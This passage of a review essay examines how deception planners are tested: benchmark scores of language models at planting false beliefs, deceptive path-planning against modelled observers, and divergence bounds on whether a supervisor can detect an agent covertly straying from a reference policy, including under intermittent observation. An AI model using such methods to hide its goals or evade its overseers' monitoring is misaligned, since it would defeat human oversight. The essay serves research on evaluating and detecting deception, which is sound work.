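| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 34% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.2% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 0% | 86% |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human baseline, and only on false-belief tasks. It matched people on true-belief tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significantly worse than people at planting false beliefs.

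Participants had to pass two practice tasks before they could start, so the human baseline excludes anyone who couldn't work out the basics. They also used a drag-and-drop picture of the rooms, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. Both choices should have raised the human score, which makes GPT-5's lead of 25 points more convincing. However, the participants were not experts and had little at stake.

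Every solver did better with true beliefs than with false ones. Slater and colleagues explain that a false belief requires the solver to control what a character doesn't see, and they regard the gap as a good sign for safety. The scores of the two Haiku models suggest a less reassuring explanation, that a solver may need very little planning about beliefs to score well on true-belief tasks. Both models solved almost nine in ten of these tasks and practically no false-belief tasks. Everyone starts in the same room and sees everything there, so a solver can often produce true beliefs just by making the listed changes in front of everybody. The gap was also only about 8 points for GPT-5, so it may not persist in stronger models.

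Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5's performance varied more from setting to setting than people's did. This difference would matter if it were real, because a solver that reasons only from the belief rule should do equally well in a hotel and at a wedding. But each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, and chance alone could produce about as much variation as GPT-5 showed on them. The true-belief tasks give better evidence that GPT-5 is sensitive to setting, because its performance varied more on them.

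The experimenters also turned each task into a quiz. The model read a story in which the goal had already been achieved and answered questions about who believed what. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the quiz for 355 of the false-belief tasks but could bring about the beliefs in only 209. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, passing 338 quizzes and solving 350 tasks by acting, though often not the same ones. It solved 74 of the 102 tasks whose quizzes it failed. Testing whether a model understands a deception in a story is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it can plan one.

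### What a script provides and what it leaves out

The experimenter knows what a scripted target believes. Olivia's belief is an entry in a table, so nobody has to infer it from her behaviour or risk making her suspicious by asking. This also makes failures easier to diagnose. Wagner and Arkin could trace each of their five failures to a particular marker that fell or stayed upright.

A scripted target also stays exactly the same for any number of solvers, unlike a person who has already been fooled once. Scripting also lets experimenters adjust the difficulty one step at a time. In NCP-ExploreToM, both people and models succeeded less often as the number of basic goals in a task rose. GPT-5 solved between 60% and 70% of the false-belief tasks that combined three or more basic goals.

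Scripted targets lack most of what makes people hard to deceive. Olivia never doubts what she has seen and never misses anything, so the solver can count on her noticing the laptop going into the drawer. ExploreToM has options for a distracted character and for one who secretly watches, but neither is among the six actions in Slater and colleagues' test. Even with those options, the targets would be inattentive only in ways the experimenters had thought of.

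Slater and colleagues acknowledge that their characters always comply and do nothing on their own initiative. Olivia doesn't ask why somebody keeps sending her out of the room, and she won't decide to open the drawer because she needs her laptop. If Ann's problem were a task in this environment, she could drag Ben out of the flat and wouldn't have to invent a parcel.

Such tests measure how well a planner works out the consequences of a known belief rule. When the intended target itself follows a known script, the success rate against that script is the planner's efficacy. Examples of such targets are a video game guard that always searches the place where it last heard a noise, a character in one of Christian's stories, and a rival robot whose sensors and search program are known. Scripted targets can also be used to compare two planners, or to find out whether a planner fails because it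 loses track of who has seen what.

A low score on a test with scripted targets is better evidence of safety when the deceiver can only arrange what others see, as in Slater and colleagues' rooms, than when it can talk. Slater and colleagues argue that planning for beliefs is almost certainly necessary, though not sufficient, for an AI system to pursue a goal covertly against its developers' wishes, which would make a low score reassuring. But a deceiver who can talk has other methods. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested persuaders who had to discover what their target knew and wanted. The language model o3 did far worse than people against a scripted bot, but no worse than people against humans playing the bot's part.

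## Deceptive path-planning and proofs about a modelled observer

If a target forms its beliefs by a simple enough rule, a researcher can prove how long any plan could deceive it. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) does this for an observer, a target that only watches somebody move and infers where they are going. In the paper's example, a convoy is taking an important passenger to one of five destinations, and the observer will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The planner looks for a route that hides the destination for as long as possible.

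### How the modelled observer guesses

The observer knows the map, the starting point and the possible destinations, which Masters and Sardina call goals. It begins by treating all the goals as equally likely, and it expects travellers to take the cheapest route. As the convoy moves, it calculates a cost difference for each goal:

*cost difference = cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal*

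The lower a goal's difference is, the more likely that goal is. Cost means distance here, so the formula measures how much closer the convoy has moved to each goal since it set out.

Suppose there are only two goals. The convoy is really going to an embassy, and the false goal is an airport. The cheapest costs are:

- *a* = 10 from the start to the embassy
- *b* = 12 from the start to the airport
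- *c* = 8 from the embassy to the airport

At a crossroads 6 units from the embassy and 7 from the airport, the cost difference is 6 − 10 = −4 for the embassy and 7 − 12 = −5 for the airport. The convoy has made more progress towards the airport, so the observer model assigns the airport a higher probability even though the embassy is nearer.

The formula uses only the convoy's current location. It simplifies a goal recogniser that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2010, which compares the optimal route that fits the observed movements with the optimal route that doesn't. The stretch already travelled adds the same amount to the route for every goal, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Masters and Sardina had shown earlier that the simpler formula ranks the goals in the same order as the original, except in some unusual cases. A planner can therefore calculate in advance how the observer will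 rank the goals at every point on the map, whichever way the convoy gets there.

### Truthful steps and the last deceptive point

A step is truthful if, at that location, the observer thinks the real goal is more likely than any other, and deceptive otherwise. A tie therefore counts as deceptive, even though an observer who can't choose between two goals has no false belief. Masters and Sardina distinguish simulation, which makes a false goal look likelier than the real one, from dissimulation, which only hides the real one.

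The observer considers all the goals equally likely at the start and eventually sees the convoy stop at the real one, so every path is deceptive at first and truthful at the end. The last deceptive point is the location after which every step is truthful. Masters and Sardina call a path strongly deceptive if it has no truthful steps before that point, and weakly deceptive if it has some.

Counting steps from the start is a poor way to compare last deceptive points. One path might stay deceptive until step 312 with 200 truthful steps left, while another stops deceiving at step 203 with only 10 left. The second brings the traveller much closer to the goal before the observer identifies it. A convoy could also delay its last deceptive point indefinitely by driving in circles, without getting any closer to its goal.

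Masters and Sardina therefore measure path completion, which is the lowest cost from the start to the real goal minus the lowest cost from the current position to that goal. When the convoy is 3 units from the embassy, its path completion is 10 − 3 = 7, however far it has driven.

### How close the convoy can get

Near enough to the embassy, the observer will think the embassy most likely by whatever route the convoy came. The radius of maximum probability is the distance from the real goal within which every location is truthful. Theorem 1 states that, for every path to the real goal,

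*cheapest cost from the last deceptive point to the real goal ≥ radius of maximum probability*

Every location inside the radius is truthful, so the last deceptive point can't lie inside it. Finding the radius without checking every location on the map is harder than proving this.

Masters and Sardina look for the tipping point, where the two goals have the same cost difference. They place it on a cheapest route between the goals. If it lies at distance *β* from the embassy, it lies at *c* − *β* from the airport. Setting the two cost differences equal gives:

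*β − a = (c − β) − b*

*2β = c + a − b*

*β = (c + a − b) / 2*

With the numbers above, *β* = (8 + 10 − 12) / 2 = 3. At that point the embassy is 3 units away and the airport 5, and both cost differences are −7.

If travel costs the same in both directions, no deceptive location is closer than 3 units to the embassy. For example, a location 2 units from the embassy must be at least 6 from the airport, because otherwise a trip from the embassy to the airport through it would cost less than 8. Its cost difference is −8 for the embassy and at least −6 for the airport, so the location is truthful. The same reasoning applies to every distance below 3. The radius is therefore 3, and the convoy can complete at most 7 of its 10 units deceptively.

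When there are several false goals, the planner calculates *β* for each and uses the smallest. A real map may have no location exactly at the tipping point, so the formula gives a lower bound on the radius, and the convoy may have to accept slightly less than 7.

The formula also shows that the best decoys lie beyond the real goal. If the airport were 18 units from the start, with the embassy on the way to it, the radius would be 0 and the convoy could seem to be heading for the airport all the way to the embassy. If the airport were 2 units from the start, on the way to the embassy, the radius would be 8 and the deception would end as soon as the convoy had passed the airport.

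### Fifty problems, scored by the recogniser in the proof

The theorem limits what any planner can achieve against this observer. To test planners within this limit, Masters and Sardina made 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three extra goals at random places to each problem. They compared four deceptive strategies with A*, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest path and is not designed to deceive.

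They cut each path off at the radius, since the rest of the path is truthful, and used Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser to test whether it was still deceptive at various points.

| Strategy | Average cost of the whole path | Deceptive at 10% of the cut-off path | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path (A*) | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Go to the false goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
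| Go straight to the tipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Go to the tipping point, leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| Go to the tipping point, avoiding truthful locations | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last strategy was deceptive throughout, and its path cost was only 15% above the minimum, compared with 74% for the strategy that visited the false goal. Masters and Sardina point out that a deceptive path need not wander. The last strategy's path took about 700 times as long to compute as the other tipping-point paths, but mainly because the program calculated each location's probabilities during the search instead of beforehand.

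The two scores of 100% throughout are little evidence of efficacy, because they follow from how the planner chose the paths. The last strategy removes every location where the recogniser would rank the real goal first, and the test then checks whether the recogniser ranks it first at any remaining location. The scores do verify the planner, since a lower score would have revealed a programming error or a disagreement between the simplified formula and the original recogniser.

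The path costs and the results for the two middle strategies are more informative, because the proof doesn't determine them. Heading straight for the tipping point often led through truthful locations, and leaning towards the false goal didn't help. Even these results depend on both the maps and the recogniser, so they would hold for the assassin's lookout only if the lookout guessed as the recogniser does. Validating the modelled observer would require comparing its guesses with those of real watchers. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) mention that later research used both measures such as the last deceptive point and studies with human subjects.

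### Driving past the airport

Masters and Sardina give an example where a person and the modelled observer would disagree. The convoy reaches the false goal, an airport, and drives on without stopping. A person watching would conclude at once that the airport was not the destination, but the modelled observer would not.

One unit past the airport, the cost difference is 1 − 12 = −11 for the airport and 7 − 10 = −3 for the embassy. The recogniser still ranks the airport first by a wide margin, and the airport stays first until the tipping point, 5 units past it. The convoy's visit to the airport doesn't change the ranking, because the path already travelled has no effect on it.

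If a person knows there are only two goals, the deception ends at the airport, where the embassy is still 8 units away. Path completion there is 2, compared with 7 against the planner's own observer. With more goals, the person might stay uncertain for longer. Masters and Sardina thought a path straight to the tipping point might deceive a person until later than the detour would, but they did not test this.

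They describe their observer as naive (it expects no deception) and rational (it expects efficient routes). They accept that an observer would probably adapt after meeting the same deceiver several times, but defend both assumptions as reasonable for a first or only encounter.

That defence is fair for a passer-by who has no reason to be suspicious. It is weaker for someone planning an assassination, who would surely expect the convoy to take precautions. It also doesn't address the airport problem, because it justifies only the modelled observer's naivety and not its failure to consider the past. Even a trusting observer on a first encounter can remember that the convoy didn't stop.

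### Recognisers that the planner did not use

An obvious next test is to run deceptive plans past a recogniser that had no part in making them. Price, Pereira, Masters and colleagues (2023) did this with twelve new strategies in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*. Their three domains also went beyond routes. In one, an agent crosses a grid and may need keys to open padlocks. In another, a robot hand stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and in the third, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Each domain had ten problems, each with three possible goals.

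Their strategies do not use a recogniser. Some use landmarks, which are facts, such as holding the red key, that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. The planner can first achieve the false goal whose landmarks overlap most with those of the real goal, before pursuing the real one. Other strategies first lead to a state from which several goals are about equally easy to reach.

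Price and colleagues also replaced the definition of a deceptive step. They call an action truthful if at least one optimal plan from the current state to the real goal begins with it. Such an action is truthful even if it serves three other goals equally well, because an observer who considers the real goal one of several possibilities has not been deceived. Applying this definition does not require a recogniser.

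They then ran two existing recognisers on the plans. One was Mirroring, which is inspired by how people recognise goals, and the other combined Mirroring with landmarks. The table gives the share of each plan during which the recogniser did not rank the real goal first.

| Domain | Plan | Mirroring | Mirroring with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with keys | Cheapest honest plan | 72% | 31% |
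| | False goal first | 92% | 83% |
| | Goal with the most similar landmarks first | 88% | 85% |
| Blocks | Cheapest honest plan | 54% | 33% |
| | False goal first | 87% | 79% |
| | Goal with the most similar landmarks first | 89% | 79% |
| Deliveries | Cheapest honest plan | 44% | 40% |
| | False goal first | 90% | 91% |
| | Goal with the most similar landmarks first | 90% | 91% |

A test of deception needs honest plans for comparison. In the grid, Mirroring failed to put the real goal first for 72% of an honest plan, while a random guess among three goals would be wrong 67% of the time. Perhaps many of these failures were ties, since the first few steps on a grid often lead towards several goals at once. Going to the false goal first raised Mirroring's failure rate by only 20 percentage points, to 92%, but raised that of the recogniser that also used landmarks by 52 points, to 83%. Judged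 only by the 92% and the 83%, the plan would seem more effective against Mirroring, although it had the smaller effect there.

The order of the strategies also changed. In the grid, the best plan against Mirroring went to the false goal first, while the best plan against Mirroring with landmarks went first to the goal with the most similar landmarks. This is weak evidence that the ranking of the top strategies depends on the recogniser, because differences of two to four points on ten problems could easily be chance. The results for the honest plans are much clearer evidence that the size of the effect depends on the recogniser.

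By the new definition, only 26% of the actions in the false-goal-first grid plan were deceptive, although the two recognisers were wrong for 92% and 83% of the plan. Price and colleagues also score plans by dividing the share of deceptive actions by the share of the cost that goes on deception. In the delivery domain, a strategy that fooled the recognisers for 69% and 54% of the plan scored higher than going to the false goal first, which fooled them for 90% and 91%. The higher-scoring strategy had a lower cost, but which one is better depends on how bad failure would be for the deceiver.

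None of the planners' strategies used these recognisers, so they were independent in the sense that matters for verification, but their assumptions were less independent. Both infer goals from a planning model of the domain, as the recogniser in Masters and Sardina's proof does, and one uses the same idea of landmarks as several of the planners. Price and colleagues included that one to test whether it would identify the real goal despite the landmark strategies. Success against both recognisers is evidence that the plans don't depend on one formula, but the tests still don't include an observer who watches for a convoy that fails to stop. Some later guarantees avoid the choice of recogniser by covering every inference method the observer might use.

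### Observers that block the road

In the work described so far, the observer only guesses the traveller's goal. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) lets the observer act on that guess by placing an obstacle at one of several points on a grid. It chooses the obstacle that it expects to lengthen the traveller's path most, given the probability it assigns to each goal.

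This changes what a deceiver needs to achieve. Suppose the observer can close one of two bridges. Closing the first adds 6 units to a trip to the embassy, and closing the second adds 4 to a trip to the airport. If the observer assigns probability *p* to the embassy and 1 − *p* to the airport, it expects closing the first bridge to add 6*p* units and closing the second to add 4(1 − *p*). It will close the first bridge whenever *p* is above 40%.

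The convoy therefore has to keep *p* below 40%, which is harder than making the airport look more likely. Lowering *p* from 30% to 10% brings no further benefit. Suttle and colleagues build this into the planner, which scores a false belief by which obstacle that belief leads the observer to choose.

The experiments, run in two small grid worlds, compared the method with deception planners designed for an observer who only watches, and with a conservative planner that prepares for the worst possible obstacle and doesn't try to influence the observer. The traveller followed its deceptive path until the observer placed an obstacle, then took the shortest way to the real goal. The measure was the length of the whole journey relative to the shortest path from the start.

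The timing of the obstacle mattered a great deal. Each world had what Suttle and colleagues call a critical deception window, a period when the observer's beliefs responded strongly to the traveller's position and an obstacle could do much harm. The window covered steps 1 to 5 in one world and steps 19 to 30 in the other.

During the window in the first world, the new planners had shorter journeys than the planners designed for a passive observer, and they matched or beat the conservative one. In the second world, they beat the older method of exaggerating progress towards a false goal throughout the window. Up to step 26, they also tended to beat the older method of staying ambiguous, but after that the older method did better. Outside the window, the older methods did better in the first world and the results were mixed in the second. Suttle and colleagues chart these results as averages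 over ten settings of the planner and call for more thorough experiments.

The measure is a clear improvement because a deceiver cares about the length of the journey, whereas a change in the observer's probabilities matters only if it changes what the observer does. But the observer is not independent of the planner. The planner uses a formula to compute the observer's beliefs and then works out which obstacle it will choose, and the observer in the test forms its beliefs with the same formula. That formula again depends only on where the traveller started and where it is now, so the observer, though it can close a bridge, still can't take into account that the convoy drove past the airport.

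The older deception planners used the same belief formula but ignored the obstacles. The comparison therefore shows the value of modelling what the observer can do, when the planner already models how the observer forms beliefs.

### An observer that learns between journeys

Masters and Sardina expected that repeated encounters would change the observer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested deception against an observer that learns from them. Their observer is a neural network that reads a path one location at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Unlike the earlier recognisers, it can in principle learn that a traveller who passes the airport is not going there.

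Cao and colleagues first trained the network on honest shortest paths, so that its initial predictions roughly matched the naive observer's. They then tested it on 400 journeys, one after another, on a grid with five possible goals. For each journey, the network received the first 40% to 60% of the path and output a probability for each goal. The researchers then updated it once, using the whole path and the true goal, before the next journey. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares.

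Their planner, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), also learns. After each journey it adjusts how it chooses paths, to lower the probability that the observer gave to the true goal and to spread the probabilities more evenly over all five goals. After every second journey it also changes the starting point for these adjustments, so that later ones should keep up better with the observer. They compared it with an honest planner, two earlier deception planners that keep several goals plausible, and a simpler learner that adjusted after each journey but didn't change the starting point.

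One of the earlier planners, the Ambiguity Model, did fairly well at first because the observer had only seen honest paths. It became less successful as it kept using much the same paths and the observer learned which goal they led to. Over the 400 journeys, DeMP kept the probability that the observer assigned to the true goal lower than any other planner did, though this made its paths slightly longer. Cao and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give the numbers in the text.

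The decline of the fixed planner is the more general finding. It supports Masters and Sardina's decision to limit their claims to first encounters and suggests that a test with one encounter per observer will overstate how well a planner does in regular use.

DeMP's own success is harder to interpret, because after each journey the observer gives the planner its probabilities for all five goals. A real convoy would learn much less. If an ambush was waiting at the airport, the commander could infer that the airport was the enemy's best guess, but not that the enemy had given the embassy a 20% probability. In the experiment, the planner trained on predictions from the same observer that later scored it.

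A second test had the same weakness. Pirates chased the traveller by heading for whichever goal the observer rated most likely. The test paired planners and observers saved after 50, 200 and 400 journeys, with 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught every kind of traveller more often as the observers gained experience. The capture rate for DeMP rose most slowly but still rose, so the planner had not fully kept up with the observer.

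An independent test would pair the trained planner with a new observer, trained on the same journeys, whose predictions the planner had never received. DeMP should still do well if it had learned to vary its paths in ways that are hard for any learner to predict, but its advantage should shrink if it had learned the weaknesses of one network. Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

The paper also contains proofs that, like Masters and Sardina's theorem, depend on assumptions about the observer. One shows that the planner's training objective is consistent with deceiving the observer, assuming that whenever the observer reports a lower probability for the true goal, it also believes in that goal less. This assumption is harmless for a neural network, but a human enemy's statements and beliefs may well differ. Another proof shows that DeMP accounts for how the observer will learn. It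 relies on second-order terms, which describe how one learning step changes the effect of the next. The experiments used a first-order approximation to save computing time, so the proof doesn't fully describe the planner that produced the results.

### When the score measures unpredictability

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, dispense with goals and beliefs altogether. Their agents learn by trial and error, earning rewards for success. After each episode, a program fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to some of the agent's moves and tests how many of the other moves the tree can predict. The tree is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for an opponent who is trying to model the agent. The agent's final reward is:

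*reward = [(1 − λ) × result + λ × (1 − 2A)] × steps left*

Here the result ranges from −1 for failure to 1 for success, *A* is the share of moves that the tree predicted correctly, and *λ* sets how much weight the agent gives to being hard to predict. An agent with *λ* = 0 is an ordinary learner. Shymanski and colleagues define deception as 1 − *A*.

In one task, the agent crosses a grid while an opponent puts obstacles in its way. In the other, a minnow tries to reach the far side of an arena before a shark catches it. The experimenters trained nine agents for the grid, using different values of the weight *λ*. For the arena, they trained four agents, saved each at seven stages, and tested all 28 versions for 300 episodes. The best balance between winning and being hard to predict came at *λ* = 0.8 in the grid and *λ* = 0.5 in the arena. At higher values, agents tended to become erratic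 and win less.

An agent could earn a high deception score just by moving at random, so Shymanski and colleagues tested whether randomness explained their results. Among agents with the same *λ*, the randomness of an episode had almost no correlation with its deception score (below 0.17 in absolute value). They also added noise to the ordinary minnow until its moves were as random as those of the *λ* = 0.5 minnow, and its deception score was still much lower. The trained minnow's moves therefore seem to have a pattern that the tree doesn't capture.

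However, a tree that predicts 40% of the minnow's moves correctly has missed a pattern, which is different from holding a false belief about where the minnow is going. In Masters and Sardina's terms, the minnow may be hiding the real without showing anything false. Shymanski and colleagues describe their trained minnow as baiting the shark, because it swims briefly towards the shark before curving away. But the shark follows a fixed rule of steering for the minnow's current position. It has no expectation about where the minnow will go next, so the minnow can outmanoeuvre it but can't mislead it.

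The trees are also weak opponents. They could apply at most three yes-or-no tests to a move in the grid, enough to distinguish eight kinds of situation, and at most seven tests in the arena. The experimenters kept them shallow to isolate the effect of the penalty. The same kind of tree supplied both the training penalty and the deception score, so the score is not independent of the training. The win rates come from separate opponents, but these didn't use the trees, so the shark would have behaved the same way even if the tree had predicted every move.

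Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that deeper or adaptive surrogates could change the results, and they suggest trying alternatives including random forests and neural networks. Part of that check would take little work because they have published the trained agents. Another group could record new episodes and fit a stronger model to them without retraining the agents. If that model predicted the minnow's moves well, the original score would mostly have measured the shallow tree's limitations.

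## A detection bound that holds for any statistical test

A stronger model can find patterns that a shallow decision tree misses, but no method of inference can reliably tell deceptive behaviour from honest behaviour if the two have almost the same probabilities. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) use this fact in *Deception in Supervisory Control* to plan deceptions without modelling how the target reasons.

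In this setting, a supervisor gives an agent a reference policy, which sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The agent instead follows its own policy to pursue a different task. The supervisor is the target of the deception, and the agent aims to keep the supervisor believing that it is following the reference policy.

### The pilot and the garden

Karabag and colleagues illustrate the idea with a four-state example, presented here with an added story. A delivery firm tells a drone pilot which route to fly. On that route, wind carries the drone over a private garden on 10% of flights. The pilot wants to photograph the garden on at least 20% of flights, and he can fly straight there whenever he likes. The firm sees only where the drone goes, not how he moves the controls.

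If he flew to the garden every time, the firm would soon notice. The best policy is to fly the ordered route on 89% of flights and head for the garden on the other 11%. The wind takes him there on another 9%, so he reaches the garden on 20% of flights and can blame the wind for every visit.

To measure how far the agent strays from the reference, the planner uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

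*divergence = sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p / q)*

Here *p* is an outcome's probability under the agent's policy and *q* is its probability under the reference. The divergence is 0 if the two policies give every outcome the same probability. It is infinite if the agent might do something that can never happen under the reference. Flying to the garden every time has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.1), or 2.30. For the best policy, the divergence is much lower:

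*0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.044*

The firm could take away the pilot's excuse by ordering a sheltered route on which the drone never drifts. A single flight over the garden would then prove that he had disobeyed. But Karabag and colleagues prove that choosing the reference that best exposes a deceiver is, in general, NP-hard, even when the supervisor knows the agent's secret task.

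### What the planner computes

On a longer journey, each outcome is a whole path, and there may be infinitely many paths. The planner avoids listing them:

1. It rewrites the divergence as a sum over states. Each state contributes the divergence between the agent's next move and the reference's next move, multiplied by the number of times the agent expects to be there.
2. It treats the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state as the unknowns.
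3. It finds the values that minimise the sum while giving the agent at least the required chance of completing its task.
4. It converts these values into a policy by working out how often the agent chooses each action when it is in a given state.

Karabag and colleagues prove that the problem in step 3 is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Standard software can therefore find it efficiently. They also prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so the agent gains nothing by remembering its past. The proofs assume that the reference also depends only on the current state, and that the agent can complete its task without doing anything the reference makes impossible.

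None of these results shows how often the supervisor catches the agent. Karabag and colleagues call the divergence a proxy for the agent's deviations and justify it by the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed paths are under each policy. For a given false-alarm rate, no other test misses fewer deceivers. The planner minimises the average logarithm of the test's ratio. That should make the test less effective, but the policy with the lowest divergence isn't necessarily the one the test catches least often.

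### Why the limit applies to every test

A supervisor raises a false alarm by accusing an agent that followed the reference, and misses a detection by clearing one that did not. Patil, Karabag and colleagues (2023), in *Simulator-Driven Deceptive Control*, note that the divergence sets a minimum for the sum of these two error rates, whatever test the supervisor uses.

Any test, however complicated, divides the possible paths into those that lead to an accusation and those that don't. Let *P* be the probability that an honest agent's path leads to an accusation, and *Q* the probability that a deceptive agent's path does. The rate of false alarms is then *P* and the rate of missed detections is 1 − *Q*, so:

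*false alarms + missed detections = 1 − (Q − P)*

If the two policies give nearly the same probability to every group of paths, *Q* − *P* is small whichever paths the supervisor flags. This holds whether the supervisor uses a neural network or an inspector's hunch, and even if the supervisor knows the deceptive policy in full.

Two inequalities put numbers on the limit. Writing *D* for the divergence, the classical bound in *Sub-Gaussian Error Bounds for Hypothesis Testing* (2021) rests on Pinsker's inequality:

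*false alarms + missed detections ≥ 1 − √(D / 2)*

The false-alarm and miss rates sum to 0 for a perfect supervisor and 1 for one who tosses a coin. With a divergence of 0.1, the sum is at least 1 − √0.05, or about 0.78, so a supervisor who accepts 5% false alarms must miss at least 73% of deceptive runs.

Pinsker's bound falls to zero at a divergence of 2 and is useless beyond that. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality is weaker for small divergences but never reaches zero:

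*false alarms + missed detections ≥ ½ × e^(−D)*

For one of the pilot's flights, Pinsker's bound is 0.85. The firm's best test is to accuse him whenever the drone passes over the garden. This test has a 10% false alarm rate and an 80% missed detection rate, which sum to 0.90, close to the bound.

However, this test catches every flight on which the pilot gets his photograph and misses only the others. He is protected because the firm would also accuse honest pilots, though half as often as it accuses him. A flight over the garden is only twice as likely under his policy as under the reference, so it is weak evidence against him.

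### Fifty runs

The divergences of independent runs add up. If one run has a divergence of 0.1, fifty have a total of 5, and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound falls to ½ × e^(−5), or about 0.003. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a sharper version that replaces the ½ with about 0.69, but this raises the bound only to 0.005. To guarantee with Pinsker's bound that the sum of a test's false-alarm and miss rates is at least 0.5 over fifty runs, the agent would have to keep its divergence to 0.01 per run.

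A low bound removes the agent's guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the supervisor will catch the agent. Over fifty flights, the pilot's divergence is 2.2 and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is 0.05. The firm's best test is now to accuse him if the drone passes over the garden on eight or more flights. That test would accuse about 12% of honest pilots and miss him about 19% of the time. The smallest sum of the two error rates that the firm can achieve is therefore 0.31, nearly six times the bound.

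### The examples on grids and city streets

An earlier version of the paper, *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (2019), contains larger simulated examples. In one, the supervisor sends the agent across a 20-by-20 grid, first to a yellow square and then to a green one. The agent aims for a 30% chance of reaching a red square. Each move goes in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in another direction otherwise, so a deliberate wrong turn can look accidental.

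The agent follows the reference until it reaches the yellow square. There the reference goes left, but the agent tries to go right, into a region where the reference heads down the grid. Once there, the agent can follow the reference again without adding to the divergence.

In the table, the last column gives the higher of the two bounds for a single run.

| Example | Reference reaches the agent's goal | Agent reaches it | Divergence | Sum of error rates is at least |
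|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and garden | 10% | 20% | 0.044 | 0.85 |
| Grid, strict reference | 0.003% | 30% | 2.975 | 0.03 |
| Grid, looser reference | 0.7% | 30% | 0.899 | 0.33 |

Karabag and colleagues concede that the agent is easy to detect under the strict reference. The agent is 10,000 times as likely to reach the red square under its own policy as under that reference, so a supervisor who knew to watch the square would need to see the agent reach it only once. Compared with the looser reference, the agent's policy makes reaching the square about 43 times as likely.

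The planner can do little about this. Reaching the red square on 30% of runs instead of 0.7% produces a divergence of about 0.88, whatever route the agent takes. The planner's policy has a divergence of 0.899, so nearly all the evidence against the agent comes from its arrival rather than its route.

Another example uses a map of part of San Francisco and a reference fitted to Google Maps traffic data to represent the average driver. The agent's goal is to patrol the intersection with the most crimes without attracting attention. It passes the intersection on at least 90% of trips, compared with 28% for the reference.

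Karabag and colleagues simulated batches of 100 trips and compared their planner with two that minimise other measures of distance from the reference. The other planners' trips were more probable under the reference. Trips from Karabag's planner looked more like those of an honest driver who happened, very improbably, to pass the intersection about 90 times in 100. This shows what minimising the divergence achieves, but it is hardly evidence that the patrol would escape notice, because a supervisor who counted visits would expect about 28 and find about 90.

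In a last example, a program searched on the supervisor's behalf for the reference that would best expose an agent with a 30% chance of reaching a forbidden square on a 4 by 4 grid. The divergence settled at 0.150, which still guarantees a sum of at least 0.73 for one run. The search method doesn't guarantee the best possible reference, so a supervisor might be able to do better.

These are all calculations and simulations, with no person or independent detection program in the supervisor's role.

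### What must be true of the supervisor

With this bound, the planner doesn't need to know how the supervisor makes inferences, whereas Masters and Sardina's radius of maximum probability holds only for an observer who guesses the way their recogniser does. Because the divergence covers whole paths, the bound also applies to a supervisor who remembers that a convoy drove past the airport. The guarantee still depends on what the supervisor expects, what it can see and how many runs it observes.

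The bound holds only if the reference and the environment match the planner's model. Suppose the wind is gentler than the pilot thinks and carries an honest drone over the garden on only 1% of flights. If he keeps the same policy, he passes over the garden on 12% of flights, and his divergence per flight is 0.19 instead of 0.044. Over fifty flights the total is nearly 10, and the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is practically zero. He would not know this, because he would still calculate 0.044. A real supervisor's expectations may also differ from the written reference. For example, the supervisor may believe that experienced pilots don't drift.

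The bound also requires that there be no other evidence. If the firm recorded the controls, the first flight on which he steered straight for the garden would expose him. Publishing the photographs could also expose him. Each extra source of evidence can raise the divergence but never lower it, so a planner that omits one may underestimate the risk of detection.

The agent is safer from detection when the supervisor sees less than the planner assumed, but planning to exploit this is difficult. *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2023) shows that finding the best deceptive policy is NP-hard when the supervisor sees only part of the agent's behaviour.

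The number of observed runs must also be small enough, given the divergence per run. Supervisors often check only now and then, which helps the deceiver. *Online Learning Of Deceptive Policies Under Intermittent Observation* (Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that pursues its own goal while appearing to comply whenever the supervisor looks. The behaviour of human supervisors motivated the work, but the agent learns from a model of what the supervisor expects to see. The target model therefore matters more again, because the agent has to anticipate when somebody will check.

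Other extensions change the agent instead of the supervisor. Patil and colleagues compute deceptive policies by simulation for systems that move continuously, and *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception* (2024) concerns deception by several agents. Neither change provides evidence about how real supervisors behave.

### Escaping detection and causing a chosen belief

An agent that escapes detection preserves a belief that the supervisor already holds, but many deceptions need the target to adopt a new one. If the convoy needs the enemy to wait at the airport, it must do more than look like ordinary traffic, because the enemy might then wait at the embassy or stay at home.

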